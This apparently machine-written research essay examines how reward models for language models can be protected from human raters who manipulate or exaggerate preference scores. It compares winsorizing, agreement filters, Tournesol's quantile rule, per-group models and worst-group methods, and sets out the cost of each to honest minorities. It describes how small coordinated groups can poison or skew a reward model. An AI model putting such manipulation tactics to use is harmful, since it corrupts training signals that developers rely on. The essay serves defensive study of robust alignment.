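A manipulator can also exaggerate within the permitted range. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the most accurate reward models multiplied each comparison's loss by its average mark. If two raters mark 1 and a third marks 3, the average rounds to 2, so the third rater doubles the comparison's weight. Wang and colleagues suggest this loss is less sensitive to mistakes because people make more of them when their preference is slight. That argument doesn't apply to someone who lies and marks every false preference as strong.

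The filter also cannot detect a habit that most raters share. It trims by agreement, and raters who exaggerate in the same way agree with one another, so their marks are kept. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.890. One vendor's raters mostly gave marks near −2 and 2, while another's were more hesitant. Wang and colleagues think the first vendor may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, although easier prompts might also explain the difference.

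### Whether filtering improves the reward model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also tests the filter directly. The researchers trained reward models with and without it and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must give the better of two responses a higher reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
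|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three closest marks, disputed comparisons dropped | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Three closest marks, disputed comparisons restored | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| All marks, disputed comparisons restored | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

Dropping disputed comparisons improved overall accuracy by 1 point. Deleting individual outlying marks, the step that most resembles winsorizing, added only 0.4 points. It raised accuracy on safety and on Chat-Hard, where the choice is between a good response and a great one, but slightly lowered it on ordinary chat and reasoning.

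A difference of 0.4 points could easily be chance. With about 3,000 tasks, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of roughly half a point, although testing every model on the same tasks makes comparisons somewhat more precise. For each version, the researchers also tried several learning rates and several saved models, then reported the one that scored highest on RewardBench itself.

The test may understate the benefit of filtering, because all three models started from a model already trained on HelpSteer2's filtered scores. It can't show whether filtering stops manipulators, since nobody planted any among the raters. It also didn't include a winsorized version. The data ablations for HelpSteer3-Preference compare subject areas and languages, so they don't isolate the filter's effect.

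### A website that limits each user's influence

Tournesol, the video-rating website that uses a version of Mehestan, limits raters' influence without deleting their judgments. According to *Tournesol* (2021), contributors choose two videos and move a slider between 0 and 100 to show which is better on a given quality, such as whether the site should recommend it widely. The designers chose comparisons over scores to avoid extreme scores and differences in how people use scales.

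The site turns each person's comparisons into video scores, puts everyone's scores on a common scale, and combines them with a rule that limits how far one person can move the result. This rule works even when a video has only one rater, whereas HelpSteer2's filter can discard someone only when there are at least four.

Tournesol's *Pipeline*, a page of its software documentation, lists a regularized quantile as the default rule for combining scores, with $L=0.1$ and the quantile set to 0.2. This rule is related to the regularized median described earlier. When many people rate a video, the pull toward zero matters little, and the result is roughly the score that a fifth of the voting weight falls below. If 75% of the weight belongs to users who give a video 3 and 25% to users who give it −1, the median is 3 but Tournesol's rule gives about −1.

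The rule therefore makes it much harder to promote a video than to demote one. A group needs more than 80% of the voting weight to raise a video as high as it likes, but only a little over 20% to push one down, although the pull toward zero limits both. This is a cautious choice for a site that recommends videos to the public. A reward model trained on such scores would be easier to turn against good responses than in favour of bad ones.

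The documentation also lists $L=0.1$ separately for each of three steps that adjust users' scales. The original Mehestan algorithm needed a smaller value at each step to keep one user's total effect on a score within $L$, so with these settings that effect could exceed 0.1. At the end, the software squeezes all scores into a range with a maximum of 100. Like clipping a reward model's output, this doesn't reduce any user's share of the influence.

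The main lesson from the live site is that each user gives too few ratings, as described earlier. Hoang and colleagues' evidence that the limits withstand manipulation comes from proofs and simulations.

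## What capping costs people with rare but honest preferences

Suppose 100 raters score two responses on an open scale. Response A is a diet tip that most people would find useful but that would harm anyone with a certain illness. It gets +2 from 92 raters and −10 from the eight who have the illness. Everyone gives response B +1.5. A's mean score is 1.04, so B wins. If the developer winsorizes the ten lowest and ten highest scores, each −10 becomes +2 and A wins.

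| Method | Average score of A | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.04 | B |
| Winsorized mean, *k* = 5 | 1.04 | B |
| Winsorized mean, *k* = 10 | 2 | A |
| Mean after a fixed cap at −5 | 1.44 | B |
| Mean after a fixed cap at −4 | 1.52 | A |
| Median | 2 | A |

Replacing five scores at each end changes nothing, because the sixth-lowest score is also −10. With $k=7$, the group still counts in full. With $k=8$, the eight raters' objection disappears, and they count as eight more people who like A. Fixed caps reduce the group's influence more gradually, and A wins once the lower cap is above −4.25.

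### The same scores with two explanations

Now suppose the eight raters are manipulators who don't have the illness and want B to win. The mean of the honest scores is 2, so A should win. But the 100 scores are the same as before, so any rule that uses only the scores must give the same answer in both cases and pick the wrong response in one of them. The correct mean is 1.04 if the eight raters are honest and 2 if they are manipulators, so even a compromise estimate is wrong by at least 0.48 in one case.

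Kock and Preinerstorfer use a similar example to show that no estimator can improve on the order of the damage term in their upper bound. A share $1-\eta$ of the honest scores equals 0, and the rest is spread evenly over four extreme values, two on each side. The nearer two lie at a distance of $\sigma_m\eta^{-1/m}$ from zero and the others at twice that. An adversary who controls a share $\eta$ of the data could erase all of these scores or plant others like them. Moving that share of the scores by the smaller distance changes the mean by

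$$\eta\times\sigma_m\,\eta^{-1/m}=\sigma_m\,\eta^{1-1/m}$$

which is the damage term without its constant. If all 100 raters in the diet example are honest, the scores for A have a standard deviation of 3.26. With $m=2$ and $\eta=0.08$, the formula gives 0.92, very close to the 0.96 by which the eight raters lower the mean.

The developer has to winsorize at least the attackers' share of the scores at each end, so protecting against eight manipulators requires $k$ to be at least 8. Eight honest objectors also lose their influence once $k$ reaches 8.

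If the eight raters are honest, choosing A instead of B lowers the total score from 150 to 104. If they are manipulators, choosing B instead of A lowers the total for the 92 honest raters from 184 to 138. Both mistakes lower the total by 46 points, so the developer should use the heavier cap only if the group is more likely to be dishonest than honest.

### How often outlying ratings are genuine

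Experiments on robust training seldom show what people with rare but honest preferences lose when feedback is capped. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on comparisons from 100 simulated raters. Some raters were short-sighted, and some made mistakes on up to 20% of comparisons, but a program calculated all their preferences from the same true reward. Reducing the influence of unusual feedback worked well, but the test can't show what a minority would lose, because no rater had different goals.

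Datasets with many raters per item are more informative. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters (15%) for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Neither sign depends directly on disagreement with other raters, but the second could exclude someone who sincerely found every conversation safe.

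The remaining 104 raters called conversations safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure in the rest. In-house experts also labelled each conversation. In 30% of conversations, the experts chose unsafe but most raters chose safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A developer who followed the majority would often have discarded the ratings that matched the expert label.

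This doesn't show how many dissenting raters were sincere. People who click at random sometimes match the expert too, and one stray "yes" to any safety question was enough to mark a conversation as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from noise.

Each response in PRISM has one rater, but researchers can follow each person across many scores. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores.

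Some disagreement persisted even when people asked about the same thing. For example, one cluster of prompts equivalent to "Does God exist?" came from seven religious and seven non-religious people. Opinions also varied more on some qualities than on others. In a survey before the conversations, people rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful responses at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

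Kirk and colleagues also simulated choosing one model for everyone in the US. When they based the choice on 100 white raters instead of 100 representative ones, the average score across the population tended to be higher, but non-white people were worse off. A plain average can therefore hide losses to a minority even without a cap. No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time, even when people compared it with only three others.

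However, not every unusual score reflects a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much human feedback comes from people who have no settled opinion. They compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One PRISM rater gave the same stock greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that differed only in wording.

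The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater scored identical responses inconsistently. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot, and 4 came from confusion about the task. Only one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled preference. But they selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. In about 80% of the PRISM pairs, the scores differed by less than 15 points.

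In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A high harm score may therefore be more trustworthy than a low one, and a cap that lowers high scores could remove good information. But part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

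Another study found little sign of stable personal preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits a separate reward to each user and tests whether it predicts that user's choices better than another user's reward does. The advantage was about 0.00 on PRISM and Community Alignment, compared with 0.33 on artificial data with strongly conflicting preferences, so the method can detect large differences. An average over all users could still hide a small minority. If 8% of users had preferences as distinctive as the artificial ones and everyone else had no distinctive preferences, the average advantage would be about 0.03.

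These results would all make sense if most people had weak preferences about most responses and strong ones about a few subjects. An extreme score for a greeting would then probably be noise, while one for a response about religion or abortion would more likely be sincere. A single cap for the whole dataset treats both alike.

### Whether strong preferences should count for more

Even if the eight raters are sincere, it isn't obvious that their −10s should outweigh the mild preference of 92 others. One argument that they should is that counting supporters ignores how much is at stake. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two models on three prompts. One model gives slightly better answers to two of them, worth 0.2 each, and the other avoids a dangerous medical error on the third, worth 100. The first model wins two of the three comparisons, although the second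 is clearly preferable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always find the preferred model.

In one study, five raters together gave more than 25,000 answers about how much they would pay to replace one response with another, as a measure of preference intensity. A model trained to make the difference between two rewards match the stated amount had 56% lower squared error on new answers than a model trained only on comparisons. This shows that the amounts contain usable information, though the test favours a model trained to predict them.

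Whitfill and Slocum study trade-offs between prompts rather than between people. Their theorem concerns a single set of preferences, which they take to be the developer's. It supports recording how much a rater prefers one response to another, but it doesn't determine how much one person's strong preference should count against other people's weak ones.

The main objection is that raters can exaggerate without penalty. If the eight raters' true score for A were −4, the honest mean would be 1.52 and A would be the better choice, but they could make B win by reporting −10. Even honest scores may not be comparable, because one person's −10 can mean the same as another's −4. Kirk and colleagues chose a numerical scale partly to let people express intensity, but they acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

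Asking about money doesn't remove either problem. The raters never had to pay, and a wealthy person might offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, so that nobody gains by multiplying every answer by ten. But a manipulator can still concentrate their influence on one question. If they answer zero on 999 questions and give any positive amount on one more, that amount would count as about 32 standard deviations, because $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$.

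Rescaling can also erase real differences in intensity. If each rater in the diet example has scored only A and B, dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation makes everyone's gap between the two the same size. The scores then amount to a vote, which A wins by 92 to 8. Rescaling erases less of the difference in intensity when each person has given more scores. *PEBS* (2026) calibrates a reward model's scores separately for 1,394 PRISM raters who had each given at least six scores. Its shrinkage method relies more on the whole group's data when a rater has provided little.

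With a fixed cap, a strong preference counts for more than a weak one, but only up to a limit that the developer has to justify.

### What comparisons do to intensity

When developers collect comparisons, they lose most information about how strongly raters feel before they could apply a cap. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and find it slightly annoying to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For poorer students, that information can determine whether they can afford college. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns to favor responses that leave it out.

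The researchers prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the voting rule based on total wins that appeared earlier. They define the Borda count of response $a$ as

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which raters choose $a$ over $b$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can assign any reward to any response. The loss also includes a small penalty on large rewards.

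The proof is short. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each reward $\hat r_a$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b\ne a}p(a,b)=\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma(\hat r_a-\hat r_b)+c\,\hat r_a$$

where $c$ is a positive number set by the penalty. The left side is the response's actual share of wins, summed over its opponents. The right side is higher for a response with a higher reward, so the order of the rewards must match the order of the wins.

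A response's Borda count equals its percentile among all the responses, as each rater would score them, averaged over raters. Every percentile lies between 0 and 1, which works like a built-in cap on extreme preferences. If a rater likes A least of all the responses, the Borda count is the same whether their score for A would be −10 or just below their next-lowest score.

Rankings preserve some information about intensity when there are many responses. Suppose 92 raters rank A first and B second, while the other eight rank B first and A last. The Borda count gives a response one win each time a rater ranks it above another response. With 12 responses, A has 1,012 wins and B has 1,008. With 13, A has 1,104 and B has 1,108, so B comes first even though 92% of raters prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the Borda count can reject an option that would beat every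 other one in a direct vote. But the eight raters would have the same effect if they only slightly disliked A, as long as they ranked it last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean score from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by mean score if raters' departures from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a technical condition also holds. The departures don't follow the same distribution when one response would seriously harm a small group and the others wouldn't. The researchers don't conclude that intensity should always count in full, because favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

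### Remedies that use more than the score

To tell an honest minority from manipulators, a developer needs information beyond the scores, such as how consistent each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking people to judge the same item again later, changing the wording without changing the meaning, and varying the order of the responses. They would exclude or give less weight to answers that reflect no real preference.

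These consistency checks are useful against careless raters but weak against manipulators. Someone determined to reject every response that mentions a certain company can do so consistently for months, while an honest person considering a difficult question for the first time may well change their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the checks also can't detect raters who consistently interpret an instruction differently from everyone else, and they haven't yet tested whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

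Another remedy is to stop combining everyone's preferences into one reward. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes choosing a response only after learning who the user is. In the diet example, the developer could then show A to the 92 people who like it and B to the other eight, for an average score of 1.96. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group, which takes fewer models than modeling each person. In its tests on several datasets of subjective judgments, this was more accurate than training on majority labels.

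When each group has its own model, a manipulator has less influence over people outside the group they join, but small groups are easier to take over. Nine manipulators who imitated the eight people with the illness would be only 8% of all raters but a majority of that group. Manipulators who agree closely with one another could also form their own group. If the developer then gave every group an equal vote in a shared decision, eight manipulators could have as much influence as 92 honest raters.

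For some questions, a developer can identify in advance whose opinion matters most. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts how members of the group targeted by a possibly offensive statement would rate it. Modelling individual raters improved predictions of the group's combined ratings by 22% over a baseline that did not model them individually. This can reveal cases where the targeted group disagrees with the majority. But such methods depend on what raters report about themselves, so a manipulator could claim to belong to the group. Checking those claims would require people to disclose sensitive information, such as their religion or a medical condition.

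The developer could also choose the response that is best for the worst-off group, as the MaxMin-RLHF method does. In the diet example, A's lower group average is −10 and B's is 1.5, so it would choose B no matter how small the affected group is. This strongly protects minorities, but it rewards people who pretend to be badly off.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and the same two responses as before, A with features (0.5, 0.5) and B with features (0.75, 0). The first rater's weights are (1, 0) and the second's are (0.5, 0.5). A is worth 0.5 to each rater, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. If both are honest, the method picks A because its lowest value is higher than B's. If the first rater claims weights of (1, −1), A appears to be worth nothing to them, so the method picks B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.125. A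 minimum group size would stop one person from vetoing a response this way, but it would also exclude smaller honest groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a related method that doesn't require rater identities. Their reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number, so the developer can favour responses whose low-end rewards are still acceptable. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, but the model wasn't given labels for which were which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. A version of the new method that used the 1st percentile of the predicted rewards did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

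Taking low-end rewards into account better protects an honest minority, but manipulators can exploit it too. If the model learned raters' preferences exactly, any group larger than 1% of raters could lower a response's 1st-percentile reward by consistently rejecting it. The experiment's data was split about evenly between the two kinds of comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect a group of 8%.

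A developer can also use the cap to flag scores for review instead of changing them. *VariErr NLI* (2024) shows how a review might work. Its annotators labeled whether one sentence supports or contradicts another and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether their own and other annotators' explanations made sense. In one published example, the annotator who had given a label later rejected it, and the researchers counted it as an error even though the other annotators had accepted it. The first round alone took each annotator about 26 hours for 500 items, so reviewing only the scores that a cap would change is more practical than reviewing a whole dataset.

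Explanations are especially useful when an outlying score rests on a fact that others can check. The eight raters in the diet example could name the illness, and a doctor could confirm the danger. Explanations are less useful for differences in values, where a manipulator can easily invent a plausible reason. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) offers a statistical way to separate real differences in interpretation from errors and from the effects of forcing people to choose one answer. But the method assumes that every rater has the same error rate, which wouldn't be true if some misreported on purpose.

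Manipulators could also approve one another's explanations or submit so many extreme scores that the developer couldn't review them all. Manipulators who kept their scores within the cap would avoid review.
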